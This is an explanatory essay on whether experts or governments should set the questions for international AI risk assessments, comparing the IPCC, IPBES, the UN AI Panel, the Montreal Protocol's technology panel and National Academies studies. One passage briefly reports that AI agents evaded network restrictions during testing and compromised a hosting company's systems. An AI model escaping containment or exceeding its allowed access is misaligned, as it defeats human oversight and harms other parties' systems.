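# Should experts or policymakers set the questions for international AI risk assessments?

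## Who writes international assessments of AI risk

International assessments of AI risk are reports in which experts review research on the dangers of artificial intelligence for governments to use. The newest body that writes them is the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (the UN AI Panel). *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN General Assembly resolution that created the Panel, sets its membership at 40 people, who serve for three years and publish one summary report a year. AI affects cyberattacks, jobs, schooling, child safety, elections and the control of autonomous software, and a single annual report cannot cover all of these in depth, so someone has to decide what to include.

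Experts can choose the questions themselves, or governments, as the main readers, can set questions for the experts to answer. In its first report, in July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) focused on some of the most pressing opportunities and risks rather than the full range. Finance ministers, or governments with no AI industry, might have chosen different ones. Bodies that assess climate and biodiversity research have dealt with the question of who should choose for much longer, so most of the experience with it comes from outside AI.

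### What a scientific assessment is

A scientific assessment is a report in which experts review and judge existing research for decision-makers, without doing new research. A laboratory does research when, for example, it measures how long a programming task each new AI model can finish unaided. The UN AI Panel, whose mandate covers only existing research, used a study of this kind in its July report. It cited the finding that the length of certain software tasks AI systems can finish unaided doubles every four to seven months, placed it alongside results from automated chemistry laboratories, and pointed to the questions that follow for labour markets and human control.

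The authors also have to judge how good the evidence is. The most detailed rules come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research. Under its procedures (IPCC, 2013), authors should express uncertainty in calibrated terms that reflect the strength of the evidence and the level of agreement among scientists, and should point out differing views that have significant support. In *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the UK government set similar but looser principles for the report series of that name, which it commissioned. Authors should acknowledge where and why experts disagree, and can record dissent. The UN AI Panel works by broad consensus and does not expect any member to endorse every point.

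Policy advisers go further than scientific assessors by recommending what decision-makers should do. The United Nations has had both kinds of body on AI. The Secretary-General convened the temporary High-Level Advisory Body on AI in 2023, and its final proposals in 2024 included creating a scientific panel. That panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy, according to its *FAQ*. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, trace this division of labour to the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation. Since 1955 the committee has evaluated radiation risks and left safety standards to others, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. In the view of Velasco and colleagues, this arrangement kept the committee's work trusted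 amid geopolitical tension.

The usual formula is "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", which is how the IPCC (2010) described the information it provides. The General Assembly used almost the same words for the UN AI Panel. A report is policy-relevant if it deals with matters on which governments have to decide, including the likely effects of their options. It is non-prescriptive if it leaves the choice between those options to them. The IPCC's governing principles (2013) call for neutrality on policy but allow authors to deal objectively with facts that bear on a particular policy.

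The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote its first thematic brief, a short report on a single issue, about an incident involving AI agents (systems that plan and act on their own). Between May and July 2026, agents got around network restrictions during OpenAI's training and testing and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, reviews approaches from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as possible options for decision-makers but makes no recommendations.

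Scientists and governments at the IPCC have nevertheless argued for decades over where policy relevance ends and prescription begins. Mahony's *Policy Relevance and Neutrality* follows the dispute over one diagram, the "burning embers", drawn for the IPCC's 2001 assessment. It used blurred colours to show at what level of warming different kinds of damage would set in, and was meant to help governments judge for themselves what counts as "dangerous" interference with the climate, a notion from the UN climate convention. A reviewer for the US government objected that even implying there was enough evidence for such a judgement came too close to prescription, while other reviewers found the diagram far too conservative. When governments met over a decade later to approve the summary of another assessment, the United Kingdom, supported by Slovenia, proposed removing all the dotted lines from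 a new version so that it would look neutral. Mahony concludes that the boundary has no universal definition, and that scientists and governments have to renegotiate it as circumstances change.

A report without recommendations can still influence policy through what its authors choose to include. The IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report contained scenarios that relied heavily on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage, which involves growing plants for energy and burying the carbon dioxide, and which was then unproven. The authors did not recommend building it, but national scenarios have increasingly included it since 2015, and critics whom Mahony cites worry that more radical options are no longer being considered. Readers may also mistake a synthesis for advice. IISD, a policy institute that reports on sustainable development, wrote that the 2026 International AI Safety Report "recommends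 layering multiple approaches" to managing risk.

### From mandate to approval

Most international assessments go through similar stages, some more formally than others. The IPCC has the most elaborate written procedures of the bodies discussed here, and the founders of IPBES, its counterpart for biodiversity, clearly modelled their rules on them, as Leclerc notes in *Procedures*.

The process starts with a mandate, in which one or more governments decide that a body or report should exist and set its scope. The General Assembly, for example, confined the UN AI Panel to the non-military domain, so the Panel's members cannot add military AI, however strong the evidence on it becomes.

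The next step is scoping, which sets the topics, questions and outline of the particular report within the mandate. The IPCC holds a special meeting to do this.

Governments, observer organisations and the IPCC's elected scientific leadership (the Bureau) then nominate experts as authors for each area of the report. The leaders of the responsible working group choose among them, considering expertise, region, gender and the mix of new and experienced authors. At the UN AI Panel, by contrast, authors are already in place when work on a report begins, because its members serve three-year terms.

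The authors draft the chapters, mainly from peer-reviewed literature, and send them out for review. IPCC drafts go first to outside experts and then, after revision, to governments and experts together. Each round usually takes about eight weeks. Review Editors make sure that the authors properly consider the comments. The IPCC created the role after a controversy in 1996, when critics accused some lead authors of breaking the rules and deliberately undermining sceptical views.

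In the last stage, governments endorse IPCC texts in one of three ways. They "accept" a full report as comprehensive, objective and balanced, without discussing each line. They "adopt" certain texts, such as the longer part of a synthesis report, section by section. They "approve" the summary for policymakers, the short version of an assessment, line by line. The reports on AI have no equivalent step. According to the press release for *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the September brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the UN neither reviews nor approves the Panel's findings.

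Scoping has a large influence on an assessment because everyone who comes later works on what the outline contains. Under the IPCC's rules, a report's subject matter must conform to the work plan that member governments approved. Experts join the author lists for particular areas of the report, so a topic left out of the outline has no authors. Review is meant to ensure a comprehensive and balanced view of the areas the report covers, so it does little for areas the report omits. When governments meet to accept the report, its volume and technical detail limit what they can still change. The summary must be consistent with the chapters, so there is no basis for adding a subject that the chapters leave out.

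Authors have some room to widen a chapter's scope, and a persistent reviewer may persuade them to use it. But an omission usually has to wait for the next report. An IPCC cycle lasts six to seven years and an IPBES cycle about three, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The UN AI Panel reports every year and can issue thematic briefs in between, so an omission should do less harm. Even so, at the pace the Panel cites, the length of the software tasks that AI systems can handle would double two or three times in a year.

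### Four bodies and their reports

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) established the IPCC in 1988. It has 195 member governments, according to Stakeholder Forum and UNEP's *Science Bodies for the Triple Planetary Crisis* (2025), and they make the major decisions together in a meeting called the plenary. Thousands of scientists contribute without pay. Three working groups cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways to limit it, while a task force develops methods for counting national greenhouse gas emissions. The main product is the assessment report, which generally has one volume per working group, followed by a synthesis. The IPCC also publishes special reports on single issues, such as the consequences of 1.5 °C of warming. It completed its sixth assessment in 2023 and expects to publish the next in 2029.

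Ninety-four governments founded the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) in Panama City on 21 April 2012. Any UN member state can join, as IPBES's *Members and Observers* explains, and about 150 had done so by 2025. UNEP provides secretariat support, but IPBES is not a UN body. Its plenary meets once a year, and a Multidisciplinary Expert Panel of 25 people supports the scientific work. Its assessments cover the state of biodiversity and ecosystems and the benefits people draw from them, and authors use Indigenous and local knowledge alongside peer-reviewed research. In January 2026 the United States said it intended to leave IPBES and more than 60 other international bodies, according to the IPBES statement in Maine Environmental News' *United States’ Announced Intention to Withdraw from Participation in IPBES* (2026). Media India reported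 that IPBES had not yet received formal notification but expected US membership to end.

The International AI Safety Report is a series of publications with a chair, an advisory panel and a secretariat within the UK's AI Security Institute. Unlike the IPCC, it has no member states. The UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Bengio, McDermid and colleagues' *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) appeared in May 2024 with contributions from 75 experts, and the first full edition followed in January 2025. The second, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), came out on 3 February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to it and had full discretion over its content, and 29 countries,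 the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated a member of its advisory panel. IISD's list of participating countries includes China but not the United States. The series covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and the 2026 edition sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic effects such as those on the labour market.

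The UN AI Panel has a wider mandate, which covers the opportunities and impacts of AI as well as its risks. The General Assembly established it by consensus on 26 August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, on the Secretary-General's recommendation, from more than 2,600 applicants in over 140 countries. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or affiliation. Two are from the United States, although the Trump administration has objected to the Panel and, the Inquirer reported, complained of a "nontransparent" selection. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, and Bengio as co-chairs. Bengio thus leads both international AI assessments.

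The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than four months after that meeting, and presented it to governments days later in Geneva at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN forum. The report has findings in seven domains, including AI science, the economy, human rights and child safety. The Panel's first thematic brief followed on 21 September. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) has announced that its first comprehensive report will come out in 2027, when the second Global Dialogue meets in New York. That year the General Assembly will also review the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the Panel, and may then decide whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference.

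## What it means for experts or policymakers to set the agenda

The General Assembly decided to create the UN AI Panel and to exclude military AI from its scope. The Panel's members then decided what to put in their July report. Both decisions shaped the agenda, so calling the arrangement "expert-driven" or "policymaker-driven" isn't very informative unless it's clear which decision the label describes. The alternative labels, "supply-driven" and "demand-driven", come from research on how governments fund science and need some adapting to fit assessments.

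### Supply of and demand for science

Sarewitz and Pielke (2007), in *The neglected heart of science policy*, asked how anyone could know whether one set of research projects serves a social goal better than another. They framed the problem as one of supply and demand. Supply is the knowledge that research produces, and decisions about funding and priorities determine its amount and kind. Demand comes from people who look to science for help with their decisions, such as water managers or health ministries. Sarewitz and Pielke argued that science policy should reconcile the two.

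The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in 1962 that scientists do best when left alone, because any attempt to steer research towards outside purposes deflects it from the advancement of science. Sarewitz and Pielke reply that, according to studies of technological innovation, successful innovation always involves continuing communication between the people who produce knowledge and the people who use it. They also see problems with simply giving users what they ask for. Well-organised groups, such as lobbies for particular diseases, can pull research towards their own interests. Demand also depends partly on what scientists have promised. Patients with spinal cord injuries, for example, ask for stem cell research after hearing scientists describe its prospects, although other routes to a treatment may exist.

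Sarewitz and Pielke's main tool is a two-by-two table. An early version, in *Pilot Study on Reconciling Supply and Demand* (Dilling, Pielke and Sarewitz, 2004), sorts cases by whether researchers produce relevant information and whether users can benefit from it.

| | Users can benefit from research | Users cannot benefit from research |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers produce the information | Capable users draw on well-aimed research | Lack of skill, institutional constraints or other obstacles keep people from using it |
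| Researchers do not produce it | A change in the research agenda could meet the need | Non-users |

They call this the "missed opportunity" matrix, because the two cells where supply and demand do not match show where science could have helped but did not. The cell for non-users is harder to judge. In a later account of the method, Pielke distinguishes decision-makers who do not need research, which counts as a success, from those who would benefit from it but do not know it. This distinction matters for assessments too, because governments can report the gaps they have noticed but will not ask about risks they have never heard of.

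Sarewitz and Pielke tried the approach on research into the global carbon cycle, at a workshop that brought leading scientists together with users from urban planning, energy, agriculture and emissions trading. Most users said they had gained little or nothing from recent advances; the exception worked on emissions trading schemes. The users could also name information they would welcome. This is thin evidence from one meeting, and the organisers could not tell whether the right research was missing or the users were failing to use what existed.

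In *Reconciling the Supply of Scientific Information with Users' Demands*, McNie (2005) observes that when the information supplied doesn't match what users want, the typical response is to supply more research, on the assumption that more is better. She sets out decisions that someone has to make instead: what type and quantity of information to provide, how to sort and package it, how to handle disputes over it, and when users no longer need it. Anyone planning an assessment faces similar decisions.

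A funding agency that finds a gap in the research can pay for new studies, but assessors have to work with the research that exists. For an assessment, then, the supply is existing research and the experts able to judge it, and the demand is the questions that governments and other intended users want answered. If governments ask about something that nobody has studied, assessors can only report the gap.

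An assessment is expert-driven if the scientists who write it make the final decision on its topics and questions, and policymaker-driven if governments or other intended users do. Consultation alone does not change the classification. For example, an assessment is still expert-driven if its scientists invite suggestions from ministries and then choose among them.

An assessment isn't guaranteed to be useful just because experts or policymakers set its questions. *Balancing credibility, relevance and legitimacy* (Sarkki, Niemelä and colleagues, 2013) draws on two workshops and eight interviews with scientists and policymakers who had worked on biodiversity assessments. Participants stressed that knowledge can be relevant to policy before any policymaker asks for it, and that supplying it may create the demand. Their example was the idea of ecosystem services, the benefits people get from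 nature, which policymakers took up strongly after the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment of 2005. Sarkki and colleagues also point out that "policy demand" is rarely uniform. For example, an environment ministry may want an assessment that the other ministries whose policies affect biodiversity do not. Anyone who describes an assessment as policymaker-driven should therefore specify which policymakers.

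### Seven powers over the agenda

Sarewitz and Pielke described the IPCC's reports of the 1990s and early 2000s as "expert-driven" and "supply-focused". Yet member governments approve the work plan to which IPCC reports must conform. The two descriptions are compatible. Scientists wrote the reports, treaty negotiators were the main users in view, and farmers, city planners and insurers had little say. One label cannot capture all of that, so it helps to separate the powers that together make up "setting the agenda":

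- Granting the mandate: deciding that a body or report should exist and which subjects it may touch. For international assessments this usually falls to governments.
- Proposing topics. Many people can do this without deciding anything. In November 2004, for instance, 27 people from industry, environmental groups, universities, carbon trading and government commented on the outline of a US report on the carbon cycle, and its organisers revised the outline, according to Dilling and colleagues.
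- Wording the questions. Suppose the topic is AI and employment. "How many jobs could AI replace by 2035?" sends the authors to forecasting studies. "Which retraining schemes worked after earlier waves of automation?" sends them to evaluations of labour policy, and the two reports would have little in common.
- Approving the outline, which includes the power to strike out a topic that others want.
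- Choosing the authors. Experts tend to notice the issues they have worked on, and a panel without economists is unlikely to do much with the question about jobs.
- Setting the deadline. A policymaker told Sarkki and colleagues that officials could not wait three years for a peer-reviewed study. A short deadline rules out questions whose literature takes long to review.
- Approving the text. This comes last, so it mostly allows people to remove or soften answers.

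Wording the questions and approving the outline matter most in deciding who sets the agenda, because together they determine what a report has to answer. The other powers limit the agenda or influence it indirectly. Control also depends on how broadly the questions are worded. A government that asks for "an assessment of AI risk" has formally set the question but left nearly every choice to the authors. If it asks for the emissions of one gas from one industrial process, it leaves them almost no choice.

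Funding is not on the list because it works through the other powers, for example when a sponsor refuses to pay for a study unless the questions change. It still deserves attention when someone designs a new body. Global Strategy Lab's *Design Options for Building an Effective Independent Panel on Evidence for Action* (2025) sets out eleven options for a planned panel on antimicrobial resistance, the ability of microbes to survive the drugs used against them. It treats funding, the governing body, the nomination of experts and the setting of priorities as separate choices. Under one option, groups other than governments could nominate up to a third of the experts. Under another, which could be adopted separately, policymakers and civil society would help set the panel's priorities.

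### Three similar distinctions

Whether an assessment body is independent or intergovernmental determines who runs it but does not settle who sets its questions, although people often treat independent bodies as expert-driven and intergovernmental ones as policymaker-driven. Member governments take an intergovernmental body's formal decisions, usually in a plenary, while an independent body has no member governments. Governments can still send questions to an independent body, as US agencies do with the National Academies, and a plenary could leave the questions to its scientists. UNU-CPR's *Designing Next-Generation Science-Policy Interfaces* (2025), a workshop report from the UN University's policy research centre, treats the choice between the two types of body as a political question whose answer may change over time. The architects of the UN AI Panel made it independent so that it could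 work quickly and keep politics out of its findings. The desertification convention instead has policymakers prepare assessments alongside scientists.

Whether a report was commissioned also matters little in deciding whether to call it expert-driven. The UK government commissioned the International AI Safety Report but gave the experts full discretion over its content, so its content was expert-driven. When experts start a report themselves, nobody has promised to read it. One person interviewed by Sarkki and colleagues described the third *Global Biodiversity Outlook* as a report without a mandate, which government representatives could ignore because they had not requested it and had no say in its content. Those are separate reasons, since a government can request a report without having a say in its content.

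Whether a report is descriptive or prescriptive depends on the kind of answer it gives. *Expert Advice and Global Environmental Governance* (2025), a study based on interviews with 18 people involved in the IPCC's work, suggests that experts may want to give advice even when governments restrict it. The interviewees worked under a rule, set by governments, against prescribing policy, yet most of them stressed the need to offer guidance on desirable and feasible responses. Whoever words the question can influence how far the experts go by asking either what each option would do or which option should be chosen.

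### The Montreal Protocol's technology panel

The Montreal Protocol is the treaty under which countries phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Article 6 requires member countries to review their controls at least every four years from 1990 on, using available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They must convene expert panels at least a year before each review, and the panels have one year to report. There are now three panels, including the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), which covers substitutes for the controlled chemicals, alternative technologies and their costs.

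TEAP is a hard case because governments set its questions, but its members take no instructions from governments. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, which the parties adopted in 2012, the panel does the tasks in Article 6 and any others the parties request at their meetings. It presents technical information, and makes recommendations when the parties specifically ask, but it does not recommend policy or judge the merit of national plans.

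The parties make requests through numbered decisions. In decision XXXVII/6, from their thirty-seventh meeting, they asked for a study on refilling in 2027–2029 the fund that helps developing countries to comply with the treaty. For the previous study of the fund, IISD noted in its coverage of the 2022 meeting that the parties' adoption of terms of reference would allow TEAP to set up a task force and start work. Another decision from the thirty-seventh meeting, according to a UNEP Ozone Secretariat document, led to reports from TEAP and its scientific sister panel on emissions of HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that factories produce as a by-product of making a refrigerant. The parties also use decisions to ask about TEAP itself, and the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP reports* lists a request for options on how to organise the panel and its committees.

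Governments set the narrowest questions when a country wants an exemption, and they also set the criteria for answering them and the deadline. Methyl bromide is a pesticide that the treaty has phased out for most uses, but a country may ask to keep using it where the use is "critical". The parties count a use as critical only if losing the chemical would cause a significant market disruption and no technically and economically feasible substitute is available that is acceptable for health and the environment. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Primer*, countries send in their requests by 24 January. A TEAP committee reviews them against the parties' criteria and publishes initial recommendations, normally in May. Officials discuss these in June or July, and the countries concerned provide more information. The committee then makes final recommendations to the parties, who decide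 at their meeting at the end of the year.

TEAP has more freedom to choose its topics in its other work. The four-yearly assessments cover the controls as a whole, so the experts judge what deserves space. TEAP also sends the parties a progress report every year and may raise any other matters it wishes. Parties often adopt new decisions after considering its reports. A question that formally comes from governments may therefore have started with a remark by the experts, and the text of the decision may not show this.

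Governments and experts both help choose the authors. The parties nominate and appoint TEAP's 18 to 22 members for terms of up to four years, and current party representatives may not serve. About half the members should come from developing countries. Committees of about 20 people do most of the detailed work, and their co-chairs appoint the members in consultation with TEAP. TEAP itself picks the people for temporary tasks. Governments keep some influence over all these appointments because TEAP has to consult the relevant country before anyone nominates an expert. TEAP also publishes a list of the expertise it lacks so that countries know whom to nominate.

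The experts control the text. They work by consensus, record minority views and do not admit observers to their meetings. When a committee finishes a report, TEAP may add comments but must forward the report to the parties unchanged, except for editorial or factual corrections that the committee's co-chairs accept. The terms of reference include no step for governments to approve an outline or a draft.

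By the definition above, TEAP is policymaker-driven, most clearly so when it handles exemptions and least so in its four-yearly assessments.

### A National Academies study

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, funded mainly by federal agencies, assemble committees of volunteer experts to answer specific questions. Their studies are also hard to classify, but for a different reason from TEAP's. The sponsor and the Academies negotiate the questions, so neither decides them alone.

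The process starts when a sponsor, such as a federal agency or a foundation, approaches the Academies, or when Congress asks for a study. Academies staff and board members then work with the sponsor on the questions, duration and cost, and produce a written "statement of task". According to the National Academy of Engineering, one of the three academies, this document defines and limits the study's scope and is the basis for deciding what expertise the committee needs. The Executive Committee of the National Research Council's Governing Board, a body within the Academies, must then review it along with a work plan and budget. This review often leads to changes. The Academies occasionally turn down a study because they consider it badly framed or outside their field.

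The Academies then choose the authors. They invite nominations from many sources, including sponsors, but the president of the National Academy of Sciences has the final say over every member, as the National Academies' *Program Sponsors* explains. Appointments are provisional at first, and the public has 20 days to comment on them. US law also protects the committee's independence. Under U.S. Congress' *Federal Advisory Committee Act Amendments of 1997* (1997), a federal agency may not use advice from an Academies committee that the agency or another federal official managed or controlled.

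Once the two sides have settled the task and budget, sponsors have no control over how the committee conducts the study. They see the report only after outside experts have reviewed it and the authors have approved the revised draft, and from then on the Academies allow only minor editorial corrections. Sponsors do keep one power over the questions, because the National Academies' *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work* requires all of a project's sponsors to agree to substantive changes. A committee that decides halfway through that it should answer a different question therefore cannot switch without their agreement.

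The Academies' staff and boards can refuse a question or press for a better one, which gives an expert institution real influence. However, the people who write the report usually join after others have fixed the questions, so the study does not meet the definition of an expert-driven assessment. It is closer to the policymaker-driven design, with a veto for the Academies. The Academies also now say that their work should have a sponsor or other decision-maker who can act on the advice, which favors the same design. Studies that the Academies pay for from their own endowment are an exception, because no outside sponsor has to agree to the task.

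| Power | Montreal Protocol panel (TEAP) | National Academies study |
|---|---|---|
| Granting the mandate | Parties, through the treaty and terms of reference | Sponsor requests and pays; Academies accept or refuse |
| Proposing topics | Parties; TEAP can raise other matters every year | Mainly the sponsor |
| Wording the questions | Parties, in their decisions | Sponsor and Academies together |
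| Approving the outline | TEAP; governments have no formal approval step | Academies approve the task and work plan; the committee structures the report |
| Choosing the authors | Parties appoint TEAP; TEAP and committee co-chairs appoint the rest | Academies; sponsors can suggest names |
| Setting the deadline | Parties | Sponsor and Academies together |
| Approving the text | The experts, by consensus | The committee, after outside review |

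In both cases governments or sponsors have strong influence over the questions and no control over the text. The Academies can decline a bad question before signing an agreement, whereas TEAP's terms of reference contain no explicit right to refuse a request from the parties. Once work begins, however, TEAP's experts have more freedom. Reviewers check that an Academies report answers its statement of task without going beyond it, so a committee that finds a neglected problem outside its task must leave it out or persuade every sponsor to change the task. TEAP's members can include such a problem in their next progress report.

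## Credibility, salience, legitimacy and boundary organizations

The Montreal Protocol's technology panel and the US National Academies both let outsiders influence the questions while experts control the text. A theory of why this might work grew out of efforts to explain why governments act on some scientific reports and ignore others that are just as sound. It holds that readers judge a report by its credibility, salience and legitimacy, and it describes the boundary organizations that work between scientists and politicians.

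### Three criteria

When governments and scientists set up the IPCC, they prioritized credibility through peer review and rigorous vetting of participants. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, argue that scientists and managers have traditionally done the same, and that they undervalue salience and legitimacy, which readers also care about.

Credibility is whether a reader perceives information as scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Few ministers can check a climate model, so they judge its credibility by who took part, which organization published the work, and whether the process let interests rather than science determine the results. Open disagreement among scientists makes credibility harder to earn, and people who dislike a report's implications will draw attention to the disagreement. An expert body needs the trust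 of both other scientists and the people who want its advice, which *Expert Advice and Global Environmental Governance* calls internal and external credibility in its analysis of the IPCC.

Information is salient if it bears on a decision the reader faces. Farmers deciding when to plant need to know when the rains will start, so a forecast of the season's total rainfall is not salient to that choice. Information can also lack salience because it arrives too early or too late, or covers the wrong scale. Many later authors call this criterion "relevance" and use the acronym CRELE for the whole set.

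Legitimacy is the reader's perception that the process was unbiased and fair, and that the people running it considered the reader's values, interests and circumstances. Because legitimacy concerns procedure, a government can believe every finding in a report and still reject it as a basis for negotiation. Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, summarize a sceptical school of international relations, whose members expect governments to treat scientific information from abroad as an attempt to gain advantage over them.

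Cash and colleagues use a simple model to show where each criterion comes from. When one scientist advises one decision-maker, the main difficulty is that the scientist may not know what the decision-maker needs (salience). If a second scientist gives conflicting advice, the decision-maker has to choose whom to believe (credibility). If a second decision-maker with different interests joins, the two care about whose problem the scientists study and which options they consider (legitimacy). An international assessment has many scientists and close to 200 governments, so it faces all three difficulties at once.

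The central claim is that a report influences an audience only if that audience rates it high enough on credibility, salience and legitimacy. Strength on one criterion does not make up for failure on another. The standard example of a failure of salience is the Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s. It addressed questions of little interest to its main intended readers, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, who largely ignored it. The early IPCC's founders took great care over credibility, but the panel ran into trouble over legitimacy when participants from developing countries questioned the lack of scientists and perspectives from their part of the world. Clark and colleagues add that meeting all three criteria appears to be necessary for influence but not sufficient, because policymakers firmly committed to a course of action may ignore even a report they respect.

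### One report, three governments

Credibility, salience and legitimacy are judgments that people make, so different people can rate the same report differently on each of them. Suppose an international panel finds that AI agents can discover and exploit software flaws faster than most organizations can fix them.

One government that reads the report has large AI companies and a cybersecurity bill before its parliament. Its own testing institute has reached similar results, and one of its nationals sits on the panel, so it finds the report credible, salient and legitimate. A second government imports all its AI, and many of its citizens work in call centres. Its officials have no reason to doubt the finding and had a fair chance to comment on the draft, but they are deciding whether to pay for retraining, and the report doesn't help with that. A third government is as worried about cyberattacks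 as the first, and its military has reached the same conclusion on its own. But none of its scientists took part, and the panel's secretariat is in a rival's capital, so it tells its negotiators not to accept the report as common ground.

The panel can't solve this by improving the report's general quality, because a change that satisfies one government can put off another. A chapter on employment would help the government with the call centres, but it would take time and pages that the government with the AI companies would rather see spent on defences. Adding scientists from the excluded country might win that country over but might also make its rival suspect political bargaining. According to Cash and colleagues, people are more inclined to find information credible, salient or legitimate when others already do, so one government's refusal can lower the report's standing with other governments.

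### What the case studies compared

Cash and colleagues combined a literature review, workshops with practitioners and original case studies in four areas. The most useful cases compare places where someone connected scientists and users against places where nobody did.

In southwest Nebraska, a water district worked with farmers, state officials and scientists on computer models of the aquifer that supplies the region's irrigation. Farmers and managers supplied the questions, such as how a cap on pumping or a switch from corn to wheat would affect the rate of depletion. Federal geologists did the modelling and used peer review, while the district's technicians collected data from local wells. Several Texas districts lacked such close ties. When they wanted to regulate pumping in the late 1990s, they didn't have the information to convince their constituents or to tell which rules would work.

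A second comparison concerns forecasts of El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific that disturbs rainfall across the tropics. The Pacific ENSO Applications Center, which opened in 1994, serves Hawaii, Guam and other islands. Its staff met regularly with water managers, farmers and emergency officials, learned what information they needed, and fed local measurements into the larger models. Southern Africa had no such organization. An institute at Columbia University in New York did some of the work but struggled as a foreign organization, and farmers often received forecasts late or did not know how to interpret them.

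In conventional breeding programmes at the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center, scientists kept farmers out because they feared losing credibility if they could not standardize their field trials. The research remained credible, but the new varieties often lacked the taste or storage qualities that farmers wanted. The center then began testing several ways for farmers and scientists to share the work, but the tests were too recent for Cash and colleagues to judge the results.

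The fourth area was fishing in the North Atlantic. Before cod stocks collapsed off Newfoundland and Labrador, the official assessments used catch data from the offshore fleet but had no comparable way to include the observations of inshore fishermen, whose falling catches contradicted the offshore claims of a healthy stock. Inshore fishermen thought the process was unfair as well as inaccurate. They also distrusted the scientific committee because it was part of a fisheries department that they saw as political. Cash and colleagues conclude that close ties between scientists and managers tend to raise the managers' confidence in the science but can lower everyone else's.

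The Global Environmental Assessment project, which included Clark and colleagues, worked on a larger scale. Its 2006 book contains nine case studies. Frank Biermann, for example, studied why global assessments of climate change and biodiversity carried far less weight in India than in richer countries. Liliana Andonova compared how people in Poland and Bulgaria responded to assessments commissioned by the European Union and the World Bank, and attributed the difference to how the assessments were carried out, from data collection to the final report. Anthony Patt studied why some farmers in Zimbabwe used rainfall forecasts in their planting decisions and others did not.

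The researchers first expected the content of the reports and the links between their producers and users to explain most of the variation. Halfway through, they decided that in almost every case the report was the wrong thing to study, and turned to the process around it, including who met whom, who asked for what, and who learned from the exchange. They also broadened their notion of influence beyond policy changes to include changes in who took part in an issue, what those people believed and wanted, and how they framed the problem. By the end, they felt able to support the claim that influence varies with each audience's judgments of salience, credibility and legitimacy.

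Case studies like these can show how a process works and refute a simple rule. The Global Biodiversity Assessment alone shows that sound science does not guarantee an audience. Case studies are much weaker at showing how often something happens or how large its effect is. Nebraska and Texas, for instance, also differ in their groundwater law, since Texas landowners have traditionally had a broad right to pump the water under their land. Political events can also matter more than anything the assessors do. In one of the nine studies, Stacy VanDeveer found that acid rain assessments gained influence in Central and Eastern Europe largely because the political context changed, while the assessments themselves changed much less.

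There is also a risk of circularity. Clark and colleagues derived the three criteria from a first round of cases, and the authors then went back to their cases to look for them. An observer who already knows that governments ignored a report can easily conclude that it lacked salience. Clark and colleagues acknowledge the general limit, saying that they set out to explore propositions and left hypothesis testing to later scholars. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), the journal article that summarized this research, concludes that efforts to apply science are more likely to be effective when people manage the boundary between knowledge and action in ways that strengthen all three qualities together.

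### Boundary work and boundary organizations

The "boundary" in "boundary organization" comes from the sociologist Thomas Gieryn. In the 1980s he used the term "boundary work" for scientists' efforts to distinguish science from other activities, usually to gain authority or money or to keep outsiders from interfering. One of his examples was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who stressed that science was practically useful when he contrasted it with religion, and that it was theoretical and disinterested when he contrasted it with engineering. Where the line around science falls therefore depends partly on who draws it and what they are contrasting science with.

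A line between science and politics protects scientists' credibility and politicians' claim to speak for voters, so both groups have an interest in keeping it. But people can disagree in good faith about which side a task belongs on, including scoping. Whether a report on AI should cover unemployment, for example, is partly a scientific question about whether enough evidence exists and partly a political question about whose worries count.

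The political scientist David Guston used the term "boundary organization" for bodies that make the line between science and politics workable. In his account, they meet three conditions. They give people the opportunity, and sometimes an incentive, to create "boundary objects", which people on each side can use for their own purposes. They involve people from both sides, along with professionals who mediate between them. And they stand between politics and science and are separately accountable to each.

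A climate forecast can be a boundary object. A water manager on Guam uses it to allocate water quickly, while a climate scientist uses it to understand a complex natural system. The National Academies' statement of task is also a boundary object. Sponsors use it to know what they are paying for, and committees use it to know the limits of their work.

Accountability to both scientists and politicians is the most distinctive part of Guston's account. He started from the economic idea of a principal, someone who delegates work to an agent and can reward or punish the agent. An ordinary agency's principals are politicians, but a boundary organization also answers to scientists. The managers of Nebraska's water districts were in a similar position between local and state interests, because a locally elected board could dismiss them but they also had to comply with state regulations. County extension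 agents, who advise farmers, answered both to a local board and to a university department. A boundary organization may lose good scientists if it favours its political principals, or lose its political funding if it serves only the scientists.

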